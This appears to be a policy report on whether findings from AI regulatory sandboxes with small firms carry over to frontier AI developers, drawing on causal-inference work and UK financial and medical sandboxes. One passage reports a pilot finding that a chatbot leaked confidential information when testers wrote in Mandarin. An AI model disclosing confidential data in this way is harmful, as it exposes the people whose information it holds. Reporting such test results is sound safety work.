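# Do lessons from piloting rules on small AI firms transfer to frontier developers?

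## What it means for a lesson from a pilot to transfer

A pilot is a limited run of a rule, a standard or an evaluation method before wider use. Governments often pilot a new rule on artificial intelligence (AI) with a few companies before applying it to a whole industry. These companies are often small, and many of them build products on AI models that another company trained. Yet much of the newer law on AI concerns the few companies that train the most capable models. Officials who write rules for those companies would like to use what they learned from the small ones. Researchers in medicine and economics have spent decades on the same kind of question, asking whether a treatment that worked on one group of people in one place will work on others.

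### Pilots, sandboxes, consultations and the companies in them

The best-known kind of pilot is the regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which selected firms test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. The OECD, a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries, says in *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* that no definition is universally accepted. Some schemes called sandboxes provide data and computing for tests instead of supervision, and others provide both.

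*Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, an overview by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank on data policy, describes how a sandbox usually runs. Firms apply and explain why they are suitable, for instance because their technology is mature enough and they are willing to share what they learn. The regulator picks a cohort, often of four to twenty organisations, and some regulators give priority to start-ups and small companies. Testing lasts from three months to two years, during which firms are in regular contact with the regulator and usually face a lower risk of penalties. At the end, the regulator writes up the lessons, either for the public or only for government.

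In 2024, for example, France's data protection authority worked with France Travail, the state employment agency, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. The project produced advice that any builder of a similar tool could use: standard prompts that steer people towards entering as little personal data as possible, and filters that block terms related to sensitive data. As this case shows, a sandbox can include large organisations as well as start-ups, but it matters a good deal which large organisations take part.

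The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, and as adopted it gave them until 2 August 2026 to do so. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) describes the Act's sandbox as a controlled environment in which companies develop, train, validate and test AI systems for a limited time, under the active oversight of national authorities. The Act requires a written sandbox plan and allows tests in real-world conditions. The paper also distinguishes business learning, in which a firm develops and tests its product, from regulatory learning, in which an authority comes to understand a new technology and how to regulate it. Officials rely on regulatory learning when they use a sandbox to justify a rule for companies that were never in it.

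The number of these schemes has grown quickly. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries in July 2026, out of 263 sandboxes of every kind in 93 countries. Of the 90, 72 were national, 11 were local and 7 spanned several countries. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the same organisation's 2025 count included only 31 national sandboxes focused on AI. Some of the increase may come from a new definition the organisation adopted between the two counts.

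In a consultation, an authority publishes a draft or a list of questions, and companies, researchers and members of the public reply with what they expect the rule to do. Because nobody has to comply with anything, the authority gets opinions and forecasts, whereas a pilot yields, at least in principle, observations.

In this report, a small firm is a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as EU law defines it, with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to 50 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 43 million euros. A frontier developer is a company of any size that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Some laws set that threshold by the amount of computing used in training. A young laboratory with 200 employees and little revenue could be both, so size alone doesn't reliably separate the two groups.

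### The argument for transfer

Written out, the reasoning from a pilot to a rule for frontier developers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule worked in the pilot.
2. It worked for reasons that also hold at frontier developers.
3. So the rule will work at frontier developers.

A good pilot can establish that the rule worked among the participants, but it cannot alone establish that the same reasons hold elsewhere. That premise tends to go unstated. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) suggest that this happens because researchers look prudent when they list what might go wrong, but invite criticism of every condition they name when they spell out what a result needs to carry over. So researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Pearl and Bareinboim want these assumptions stated openly, as "licenses to transport" a result, and it is reasonable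 to ask the same of regulators.

There is a reasonable case for the unstated premise where one law covers both groups, because the legal text and the regulator are the same. If the start-ups in a pilot cannot agree on whether a company that adjusts someone else's model counts as the model's provider, the fault lies in the wording, and lawyers at a frontier developer will have to interpret the same wording. Officials who have drafted a template, discarded half of it and redrafted it can also use that experience when they deal with a larger company.

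Some technical findings also seem likely to transfer. The OECD describes Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which 17 organizations that use AI worked with 16 specialist testers. One chatbot handled questions safely in English but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin. That failure does not seem to depend on how many people the chatbot's owner employs, so testing in several languages is sensible advice for anyone with a language model.

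Three differences weigh against this, and the first is scale. A start-up's hiring tool has one purpose and a list of customers, while a frontier model may be used by millions of people in ways nobody specified in advance.

Whether a lesson transfers also depends on the threat model, meaning the account of which harms a rule should prevent, who or what causes them, and how. Skewed data may lead a hiring tool to reject applicants unfairly, one at a time, and an auditor can look for the pattern in the records. Rules for frontier developers often address rarer and larger events, such as a model helping someone mount a major cyberattack. An audit that catches skewed hiring data may do nothing to prevent such an attack.

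Firms also differ in compliance capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise and access to systems that they can put into meeting a rule. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that start-ups and small firms may lack the funds to sit out a long period of legal uncertainty. Frontier developers have the funds, and they can also inspect and retrain their own models, which a start-up that rents a model generally cannot. But their expertise makes supervision harder when it exceeds the regulator's. The OECD meeting left open the question of how public bodies can build the expertise to supervise sandboxes that include frontier-level systems. This weakens the argument that lessons transfer because the same regulator oversees both kinds of firm. An office that is competent to supervise a hiring tool may lack the expertise to supervise a frontier model, even with the same staff and statute.

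### Internal and external validity

A pilot's finding has internal validity if the rule, and not something else, produced the change among the firms studied. External validity is the degree to which a result found in one group or setting holds in another. In *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, Degtiar and Rose (2021) divide this into two cases. A researcher generalises when the study group is part of the population of interest, and transports when that population lies at least partly outside it. Using a pilot with start-ups to support a rule for all AI companies, including start-ups, is therefore generalising, while using it to support a rule for frontier developers alone is transporting.

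A difference between pilot firms and frontier developers matters only if it is an effect modifier, a feature of a firm or setting that changes how large a rule's effect is. If the pilot firms were in Madrid and the frontier developers in San Francisco, the difference in location would be harmless as long as the rule had the same effect in both places. Degtiar and Rose show that error arises when the effect varies between types of participant and the types that respond unusually strongly or weakly are also unusually likely to be in the study.

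They list four places where a study and its target can come apart, and AI sandboxes are exposed on each.

- **Subjects:** the firms differ.
- **Setting:** the pilot may have covered one country or one sector.
- **Treatment:** a firm in a sandbox gets advice from the regulator and often some shelter from fines, so the thing on trial is the rule plus a helpful official. Under the final law a company may get the rule alone.
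- **Outcomes:** a scheme that lasts a few months cannot record harms that take years to appear.

Most statistical methods for transferring results account only for differences between subjects and assume that the setting, treatment and outcomes match.

Applying sandbox evidence more widely usually raises two problems, which Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, treat as separate, with separate solutions. Sample selection bias arises when the participants don't represent the population they come from, as when only the most eager start-ups apply. The problem of transport arises when the evidence is applied to a different population. A regulator who generalizes from eager start-ups to all start-ups, and then to frontier developers, has to justify both steps, because correcting the sample of start-ups doesn't show that the results hold for frontier developers.

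### Reweighting, and where it stops

When the groups differ in a known way, there is a standard correction. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in every age group. New Yorkers in their example are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result would mislead. The remedy is to take the effect at each age, multiply it by the share of New Yorkers of that age, and add up. For firms instead of people, the formula reads:

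$$\text{effect in target} = \sum_{\text{types}} (\text{effect for the type}) \times (\text{share of the type in the target})$$

It rests on the assumption that a firm of a given type responds alike in the pilot and outside it.

In an invented example, a regulator tries out a rule that outside experts must test every AI product before release. Forty companies take part: 30 start-ups that build on rented models and 10 mid-sized software companies. The number of products per hundred found to have a serious fault after release falls by 20 among the start-ups and by 10 among the mid-sized companies. The average fall across the forty companies is 17.5.

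| Type of company | Number in pilot | Fall in faulty products per 100 | Share under rule A | Share under rule B | Share under rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up on a rented model | 30 | 20 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Mid-sized software company | 10 | 10 | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Frontier developer | 0 | unknown | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Rule A covers start-ups and mid-sized companies in different proportions from the pilot. The formula gives 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, which is somewhat less than the pilot average, and the regulator can defend that number. Under rule B, half of the companies are frontier developers, so the formula gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 7, plus half of the figure for frontier developers, which nobody has measured.

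If frontier developers respond as start-ups did, the total improvement is 17. If they already do such tests and the rule changes nothing, it is 7. If the outside tests crowd out better in-house ones and faults rise by 10 in a hundred, it is 2. A regulator might make no assumption about how frontier developers will respond, and know only that 30 in every hundred frontier products have serious faults today. The rule could then remove serious faults from at most 30 of every hundred products and add them to at most 70, so the overall effect lies between an improvement of 22 and a deterioration of 28. Under rule C, which applies only to frontier developers, the forty companies get a weight of zero, so their measured results don't affect the total.

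The pilot lacks overlap, which requires at least some firms like those the rule will cover. Adding more start-ups would not help, because even four thousand of them would get a weight of zero. Only an assumption about why the rule worked can fill the gap. Perhaps the start-ups had never tested anything before, in which case a company with a large testing team would gain little. Or perhaps outsiders notice problems that insiders have stopped seeing, in which case a frontier developer might gain as much as anyone. The pilot's numbers would be the same under either explanation.

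Medical researchers have tested ways to predict a treatment's effect in a population that includes kinds of people missing from the trial data. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, used a real trial that compared two text messages, one offering a self-sampling kit for sexually transmitted infections and the other a visit to a clinic. They removed all the women from the data, then tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Among the men in the trial, 53% of those offered the kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered the visit.

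The researchers could restrict the question to men, leave sex out of the calculation and let men stand in for women, or use outside knowledge about how women respond. They could check the results because the original trial had included women. The kit worked better for men, so the first two approaches both overstated the benefit when the men's result was applied to the whole clinic. Accurate outside knowledge brought the estimate close to the right one, though less precise, while inaccurate knowledge again made it too high. The accurate case was a favorable test, because the researchers used figures from the full trial itself as a stand-in for good outside evidence.

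Their most useful point for regulators is that ignoring the missing group assumes more than bringing in outside knowledge does, even though it looks more modest. Ignoring the group amounts to assuming, with complete certainty, that it responds exactly as the others do. A regulator who applies start-up results to frontier developers without comment has made that assumption, and would assume less by writing down a range of plausible responses.

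Even with overlap, a regulator can draw the wrong lesson by sorting firms on the wrong trait. In a variant of their example, Pearl and Bareinboim have the trial record people's language skills instead of their age, although age shapes the response. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills may differ widely in age, and so may react differently. Headcount could mislead in the same way. If a company's response depends on its model's capability or its access to the model's inner workings, then a 200-person frontier laboratory and a 200-person maker of hiring software do not belong in one category, and reweighting by size would produce a wrong answer that looks precise.

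### Pilots happen where people are willing

If a regulator persuades one or two frontier developers to join the pilot, overlap holds, but only barely. Another problem remains, and the best measurement of it comes from the letters that American electricity companies send to their customers.

The firm Opower mailed households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) analysed 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. He used the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, to predict the effect at the next 101, adjusting for household characteristics. The conditions for extrapolation were very good, with huge samples, ten replications across the country and one simple treatment. The predictions still overshot the average saving by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press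 reports at the time gave the saving as around 2%, so the error was between a fifth and a third of the effect.

Utilities in environmentally minded areas signed up earlier, and their customers also responded more. Many utilities started with heavy users, who had more energy to save. Investor-owned companies waited until others had shown results, and the letters had less effect on their customers. Allcott doubts that even 111 trials allow an unbiased prediction for the whole country, because his data did not capture everything that made a site likely to join.

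He also retells a higher-stakes case from surgery. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on the artery in the neck, limited to experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials went well and the operation's use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not been in the trials.

AI sandboxes select for firms that are willing and able to take part, because firms volunteer and the regulator then chooses among them, partly for the maturity of their technology and their readiness to share. According to the Datasphere Initiative, common reasons for staying away include worries about intellectual property, confidentiality and liability. These worries probably weigh heavily on a company whose main asset is an unreleased model. Results from a frontier developer that volunteers are therefore weak evidence about one that refuses, and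 binding rules are needed largely because some developers refuse. Selection can also bias a pilot the other way, making the rule look less effective than it is. As Allcott points out, an organisation keen on trying new programmes may already run many good ones, so one more adds little.

The OECD recommends that authorities recruit a mix of small and large firms so that the lessons are representative. That would help with overlap, provided the large firms join as participants. The Datasphere Initiative reports that large companies may also enter a sandbox as technical suppliers or hosts. If a cloud company only lends the computers, the sandbox doesn't show how the rule affects that company.

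### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose that a pilot ends and none of the systems in it has caused a serious incident. If the true rate of incidents is *p* per system, the chance that *n* independent systems all stay clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that still fits a clean record, at the customary 95% level, is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

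Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this bound for small first trials of medical treatments, and warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. With 4 systems the upper bound is about 53%, so a pilot with no serious incidents is compatible with half of such systems causing one. With 11 systems the bound is about 24%. The UK's pilot of medical AI and Spain's pilot of the AI Act were about that small, and even a cohort of 20 leaves the bound at 14%.

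*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons with more than 30 cases and no disasters estimate the upper bound on the disaster rate as roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. For AI systems, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 systems without an incident.

Small pilots can still rule out very common failures. Carter and Woolson consider a cancer drug that causes some hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and calculate how many people they would need to test an add-on treatment meant to prevent it. If none of seven patients given the add-on loses hearing, they can conclude at the 90% level that the rate with the add-on is below 31%. A regulator can use a small pilot in the same way to screen out a rule or product that fails very often.

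The formula gives weaker evidence for frontier AI than it appears to, because it requires independent systems. Eleven products that all run on one company's model may share a flaw, so they count for far fewer than eleven. The bound also applies only to the kind of system in the sample. Far fewer than 3,000 independent frontier models exist, so no pilot could show by counting that serious incidents are as rare as 1 in 1,000. Without a comparison group, a pilot with no incidents also does not show that the rule prevented them.

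### Three kinds of lesson

"The rule worked" can mean that companies understood it and carried it out, that it cost a tolerable amount, or that it reduced harm. Each claim needs different evidence and transfers differently to frontier developers.

Small pilots are best at testing whether companies can understand a rule and carry it out. One competent firm misreading a definition is enough to expose a fault in the drafting, so the small number of firms matters little. Failures transfer better than successes, but only when frontier developers would face the same problem. They will meet the same ambiguous text that confused a start-up, but they won't fail for lack of a lawyer. If twelve people can comply with a rule, a company of thousands can do so more easily, provided the task is the same. Describing the foreseeable uses of a hiring tool takes an afternoon or a week, while doing so for a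 general-purpose model may be impossible. A pilot with start-ups also can't find faults in clauses that apply only to frontier developers.

To use cost figures from a pilot, a regulator needs to know how costs grow. Some costs, such as reading the law and setting up a filing system, are much the same for every firm. Others rise with the number of products, users or tests. A start-up's total can inform an estimate for a frontier developer only if someone has separated these parts and knows what drives each of them. Firms also differ in what they can afford, so a rule that proved too expensive in a pilot may be affordable for the firms it will eventually cover.

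Harm reduction is the hardest result to show and to transfer. It requires a comparison with firms not under the rule, enough cases to detect a change in rare events, overlap, and a threat model that the pilot and the final rule share. The usual sandbox process of selection, supervised testing and a final report includes no comparison group, and cohorts of four to twenty are too small to detect changes in rare events. Regulators are also not always looking for evidence of reduced harm. The OECD, which concedes that the impact of AI sandboxes is difficult to measure, suggests tracking outcomes such as how fast compliant products reach the market, whether rules become clearer, and whether laws and standards change as a result, but its examples do not include reduced harm to people.

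## The UK financial regulator's sandbox for start-ups

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) designed the first regulatory sandbox in 2015 and opened it to applicants in June 2016. Other governments soon copied it, and by 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*). Most companies in the FCA's scheme have had little to do with AI, and most have joined to test a product, not a draft rule. But the scheme has run long enough for two teams of economists to measure its effect on companies, and one team checked whether that effect depends on a company's size.

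### From application to exit

A company needs authorisation from the FCA before it can carry out regulated financial activities in the UK. A start-up therefore has to pay for lawyers and paperwork before it knows whether anyone wants its product. The sandbox's founding document, the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), proposed a restricted authorisation that lets such firms run only an agreed test, with lighter requirements because the activity is smaller.

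Companies that already hold an authorisation worry instead that the regulator will object to a new product after launch. The FCA can give them guidance on how its rules apply to the test, waive particular rules, or send a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test if the company keeps to the agreed conditions. A start-up and a bank in the same sandbox may therefore receive quite different treatment, which makes them harder to compare.

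The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the current process:

1. The firm applies online, and the sandbox team decides within two to three weeks whether the application can go further.
2. A panel of senior FCA staff considers it and accepts or rejects it, usually within another 8 to 12 weeks.
3. An accepted firm gets its own case officer and about four weeks to prepare the test.
4. If the firm needs a restricted authorisation, it makes a separate application for one.
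5. The firm runs its test, normally for about six months.
6. The firm leaves the sandbox and sends the FCA a final report within three months. If it held a restricted authorisation and wants to go on trading, it applies to have the restrictions lifted.

Every firm must also have a plan for ending its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), which covers the first year, describes further safeguards for particular tests. The regulator often required firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. A qualified adviser usually checked financial advice given by software. In one test, customers received an automated report with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

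These precautions are sensible, but they limit what anyone can learn about risk. If an adviser catches the bad recommendations, the test shows how the software performs with an adviser checking its work. The FCA could have learned something about the software alone by counting how often advisers stepped in, but its report doesn't give that figure.

### Who gets in

In the first year, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. Of these, 41 had tested or were testing when the FCA reported, and nine could not test, some because they failed to reach agreements with the partners they needed. Three quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests. Of those, about 90% were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after the test. There was no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how many would have made the same progress without the sandbox.

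Most of the obstacles firms met came from being small and new. Some banks refused to open accounts for them, particularly if they worked with digital currencies. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, and firms without existing customers had trouble finding people to test on. A regulator can learn a lot from these problems about barriers to entering finance, but little of that would apply to a company with plenty of capital and millions of users.

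Large firms took part even in the first year. An established bank worked with a small technology provider to offer its customers an app that encouraged saving, and the FCA reports that users saved at a significantly higher rate than a control group of comparable customers. This is better evidence than most sandbox tests produce, but it is about the effect of an app rather than a rule.

Start-ups have still dominated. In 2025 the sandbox and a sister service that answers firms' regulatory questions received 194 applications between them, and the FCA's *Innovation Insights* puts the share of start-ups with fewer than ten employees at 87%. The sandbox accepted 13% of its applicants, down from about a third in its first year. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of recent applications involved AI, up from 31% in 2025.

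The entry rules also require applicants to show that they need support. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* count it against a firm if it has "significant regulatory compliance resource" or a dedicated FCA supervisor it could ask instead. This is a reasonable way to ration places, but it means that the regulator selects against firms with compliance capacity.

### What entry did for fundraising

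*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses data on the capital that UK fintechs, companies that apply new technology to finance, raised between 2014 and 2019. It compares firms that joined the sandbox with a large group of similar firms that did not. The FCA admitted firms in successive cohorts, and the paper makes use of their different entry dates. If every firm had entered on the same day, a general boom in fintech investment could have explained a jump in funding, but a boom is a less likely explanation for a rise that follows each cohort's own entry date.

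After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive, and they patented more.

The researchers argue that the sandbox helps firms raise capital by giving investors information they could not easily find themselves and by lowering the cost of dealing with regulation. The effect was particularly strong for smaller and younger firms, which investors usually know least about. Firms that entered the sandbox also attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from outside the UK, who would have known less about the firm to begin with. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less guidance from a case officer.

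A survey of participants by the consultancy Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance fits the last of these findings. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports that most firms found the authorisation process daunting, and that start-ups new to financial regulation struggled more than those already familiar with it. The newcomers also seem to have benefited most from the help.

The funding data therefore indicate that the sandbox's effect varies with a firm's size and legal expertise. Quoting the 15% as the effect of a sandbox on companies in general would overstate the benefit to large and expert ones. A frontier developer with its own regulatory lawyers and investors who already follow it closely has neither of the problems that the sandbox appears to solve.

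The data cover fintechs, and a trend among them can't establish how much smaller the benefit would be for an AI company thousands of times larger. The benefit might shrink gradually as firms grow, or it might disappear once a firm hires its first compliance officer. Size may also be a proxy for other factors, because the findings on investors and chief executives suggest that the benefit depends on how much investors know about the firm and how much the firm knows about regulation.

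### Better firms, or firms made better?

Hellmann and colleagues studied the first five cohorts, which entered between 2016 and 2019, and found less favourable results. They excluded companies more than seven years old and matched each remaining sandbox company with a start-up founded in the same year in the same industry. Dropping companies with missing data left 46 sandbox companies and 46 matched start-ups for the analysis of annual reports, and 38 of each for fundraising.

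Their design separates two ways in which sandbox companies could come out ahead. The FCA may admit better companies, or better companies may apply, which the researchers call screening. Or the companies may improve once they are in, which they call momentum. In simplified form, their equation is:

$$\text{outcome} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{ever admitted} + \gamma \times \text{after entry} + \text{controls}$$

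The first variable equals 1 for every company that ever enters the sandbox, even in the years before it enters, so *β* captures screening. The second switches from 0 to 1 when a company enters, so *γ* captures momentum. The controls include the company's age, its industry, the calendar period and whether it is headquartered in London.

The unadjusted averages already hint at the answer:

| | Matched companies | Sandbox companies, whole period | Sandbox companies before entry | Sandbox companies after entry |
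|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Share of quarters in which a company raised capital | 12.8% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 16.2% |

Sandbox companies were larger than their matches and raised money more often, but they did not raise it more often after entry than before. The full analysis gave similar results, with some screening estimates statistically significant but no significant momentum estimates for company size or fundraising.

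In a sample this small, even a large effect can be "not significant". For employees, the estimate and its reported t-statistic imply a 95% range from about a quarter fewer staff after entry to nearly 80% more, so we can learn almost nothing about growth from the data. The fundraising estimate is more precise. It shows a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of raising capital in a given quarter, with a range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. Cornelli and colleagues found a 50% increase, which would be nearly 10 points on the pre-entry rate of 19.6% and so falls outside that range. If their firms started from a similar rate, the small sample does not explain the whole disagreement.

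Hellmann and colleagues point instead to a difference in method. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entering the sandbox vary with fixed characteristics of the company, while Hellmann and colleagues adjusted for company characteristics and estimated one effect for all companies. This could matter a good deal, because if some companies gain and others don't, the average effect may be too small to distinguish from zero.

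This reconciliation is not fully convincing, though. Hellmann and colleagues excluded older companies, which left the kind of firm that should have gained most according to the other study, and they still found no gain after entry. Their choice of comparison companies doesn't seem to explain the result either. They repeated the analysis with sandbox companies alone, comparing those that had entered with those still waiting, and the results were similar. It remains unclear which study is closer to the truth about momentum.

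Both answers are discouraging for a regulator thinking about large AI companies. If Cornelli and colleagues are right, the sandbox mainly benefits firms that are small, young or new to regulation. If instead Hellmann and colleagues are right, much of the apparent benefit predates the firms' entry into the sandbox, so their success is a poor guide to how other firms would do.

The results for companies that never took part are more promising for transfer. Hellmann and colleagues found that when a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more companies there raised capital after a year. The evidence is fairly thin, with only 23 industries for new companies and 18 for fundraising, and only some of the time lags they tried gave significant results. But the proposed mechanism is easy to believe. The first regulated platform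 for equity crowdfunding, where members of the public buy shares in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone who starts a similar platform now knows that the regulator is likely to accept this.

A large crowdfunding platform could use that interpretation of the rules as easily as a small one, but it would not help an AI company decide whether its model is safe to release.

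### Funding and harm

Both studies measure business outcomes (capital raised, survival, patents and company size). Neither measures whether customers lost money, received bad advice or were defrauded. A sandbox could therefore raise firms' funding while leaving consumers worse off, and these studies would not detect the harm.

The FCA set up the sandbox to promote competition, not to measure harm, so it would be unfair to fault it for not doing so. The 2015 plan lists the expected benefits as a quicker and perhaps cheaper route to market, easier access to finance, more products tested, and the chance to build consumer safeguards into new products early.

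Consumer protection was also on that list, however, and the FCA's first-year report gives indicators of success for it. All tests followed the standard safeguards, the FCA and the firms developed additional ones for particular tests, and one firm used its exit plan when too few customers signed up. These indicators show that the safeguards existed and that one worked when needed, but not how much harm they prevented. The tests could hardly have shown that, because the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* describes them as typically small, short and limited to few consumers.

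The reply therefore defends the sandbox against criticism but also limits what its results can be used to show. The case for rules on frontier developers usually rests on preventing serious harm, and even a strong record of helping small firms raise money cannot support that case.

When the FCA made the case for a sandbox in 2015, it took its estimates of the effects of regulatory uncertainty from other industries. A study of medical technology suggested that uncertainty could lengthen the time to market by about a third, and a report on drug development suggested that it could lower company valuations by about 15%. The FCA disclosed where the figures came from, so readers could judge how well they applied to finance.

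### The AI schemes, with banks in them

The FCA has recently moved closer to trying out rules. In one sandbox cohort, firms that intend to issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, are testing how proposed requirements would work in practice. By design, the participants come from the group that the rules will cover. *Innovation Insights* announces that the FCA will do more testing in cohorts, to build comparable evidence on policy proposals, and will try to attract more established firms.

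Established firms are already prominent in AI Live Testing, in which companies work with the FCA and Advai, a London firm that tests AI systems, to develop AI applications and use them in real markets. One aim, according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), is to understand the risks of AI and how to reduce them, in support of the regulator's approach to supervision. The FCA reports that the first group had seven members, including NatWest, Santander, the app-based bank Monzo, and Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group. The FCA (2026) named eight firms for the second group, including Barclays, UBS, the credit-data company Experian and Scottish Widows again. This group is testing AI for uses such as investment support, payments made by AI agents and money-laundering detection.

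A second scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for experiments at an earlier stage. Firms get computing power, AI tools and artificial data sets in a secure cloud environment. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*, 22 of 132 applicants joined the first cohort, and 21 organisations from 199 applications joined the second, which runs until 31 December 2026. Many participants are little-known technology companies, but they also include Scottish Widows and a charity, the Money Advice Trust.

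One frontier developer, Anthropic, is also involved, but only as a supplier. The FCA announced in July 2026 that Anthropic gives the second cohort access to its Claude models. The scheme therefore doesn't test any rule on Anthropic itself.

The two schemes also don't test new rules for the banks. The FCA has said that it will rely on existing frameworks rather than add regulations for AI. The law firm CMS (2026) quotes a speech in which Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, promised "no new rules" and said that lessons from the AI schemes would go into examples of good and poor practice. The FCA published these in October 2026 as *AI in financial services* (2026), drawing on both schemes, its ordinary supervision and its contacts with industry. The examples can show banks and start-ups what the regulator expects, but they don't measure what either scheme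 achieved. An evaluation of AI Live Testing is due in the first quarter of 2027.

That evaluation could help show whether company size matters, because it will cover large banks and small companies that worked with the same regulator and technical partner. Fourteen companies are too few for statistics but enough to show whether, say, Barclays and a start-up had the same difficulties monitoring a live system, and the FCA could report the two groups separately. Even then, a large bank is only a partial stand-in for a frontier developer. It has the lawyers, the money and long experience of supervision, but the FCA is testing how it uses AI in financial services, where the relevant harms include unsuitable advice and missed money laundering. The test does not cover how a developer trains a general-purpose model or what strangers might do with it.

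## The UK medicines regulator's trials of medical AI

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices in the UK, including software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients. In 2024 it set up the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. The MHRA wanted to learn where its existing rules fit AI badly, whereas the FCA's sandbox mainly helps firms get products to market. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), companies tested their own products while officials and outside experts searched the relevant laws, standards and guidance for gaps. The pilot could show where companies and officials are unsure what a rule requires, but it can't show that any rule worked, because nobody tried out a draft rule.

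### Who took part, and how

The MHRA accepted applications for two weeks in the autumn of 2024 and received about 40. Of the 39 in its breakdown by size, 30 came from firms with 50 employees or fewer and only two from companies with more than 250. The MHRA suggests that large companies may have needed more than two weeks to get internal approval. It admitted five applicants, one of which became insolvent and withdrew. The four that finished included Philips, a multinational maker of medical equipment.

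The MHRA chose companies that were ready to start and had their own data, a place to run tests and available staff, whereas the FCA prefers applicants that need support. Participation was free, but the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* states that companies had to pay for their own studies and data. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about firms that lack the means to test their products.

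Each project had four stages. Officials studied the product and the rules that applied to it, agreed a test plan with the company, oversaw the tests and then wrote up the findings. The tests took place in up to three settings:

- **Simulation:** regulators, clinicians and technical experts discuss a problem in a workshop.
- **Virtual:** the company runs its product on real or artificial data, away from patients.
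- **Real world:** the product runs where clinicians would use it, but nobody bases a decision about a patient on its output.

Applicants' most common uncertainty was whether their product counted as a medical device. Three of the four participants that finished had hoped to explore that question, but the MHRA left it out because time was short and other regulators were already looking at it.

### What the companies found

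AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions using retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in a curated database, here mostly official NHS treatment guidelines, and a language model writes an answer from them. Human reviewers checked its answers to 436 questions and found no hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that are false or have no basis in the source. ChatGPT-4o, the baseline, produced 23 in the same number of answers. Finding none in 436 answers is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.7%, but chance can't explain the gap between the two systems.

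An earlier version of SmartGuideline showed a trade-off between avoiding hallucinations and answering every question. It also produced no hallucinations in 413 answers, but it failed to answer 35 questions, while ChatGPT-4o was given 80 of the questions and answered them all. AutoMedica then added data on medicines, and in the later test SmartGuideline failed on only 5 questions, against 3 for ChatGPT-4o. The tool was still sensitive to wording, as it could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

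The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because SmartGuideline also had strict safety rules and the baseline was a general chatbot. AutoMedica also didn't have time to check whether its approach works with other language models. The MHRA still recommends that guidance encourage retrieval, which is reasonable advice but is based on evidence from one product.

Newton's Tree tested FAMOS, a service that monitors AI products after hospitals start using them. It tracks the quality of the input data, changes in the AI's output and how often staff agree with it. The company tried it on software that reads chest X-rays, with 180 reports at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. In Glasgow, readers agreed with the AI more often over time, while in Leeds agreement stayed roughly level.

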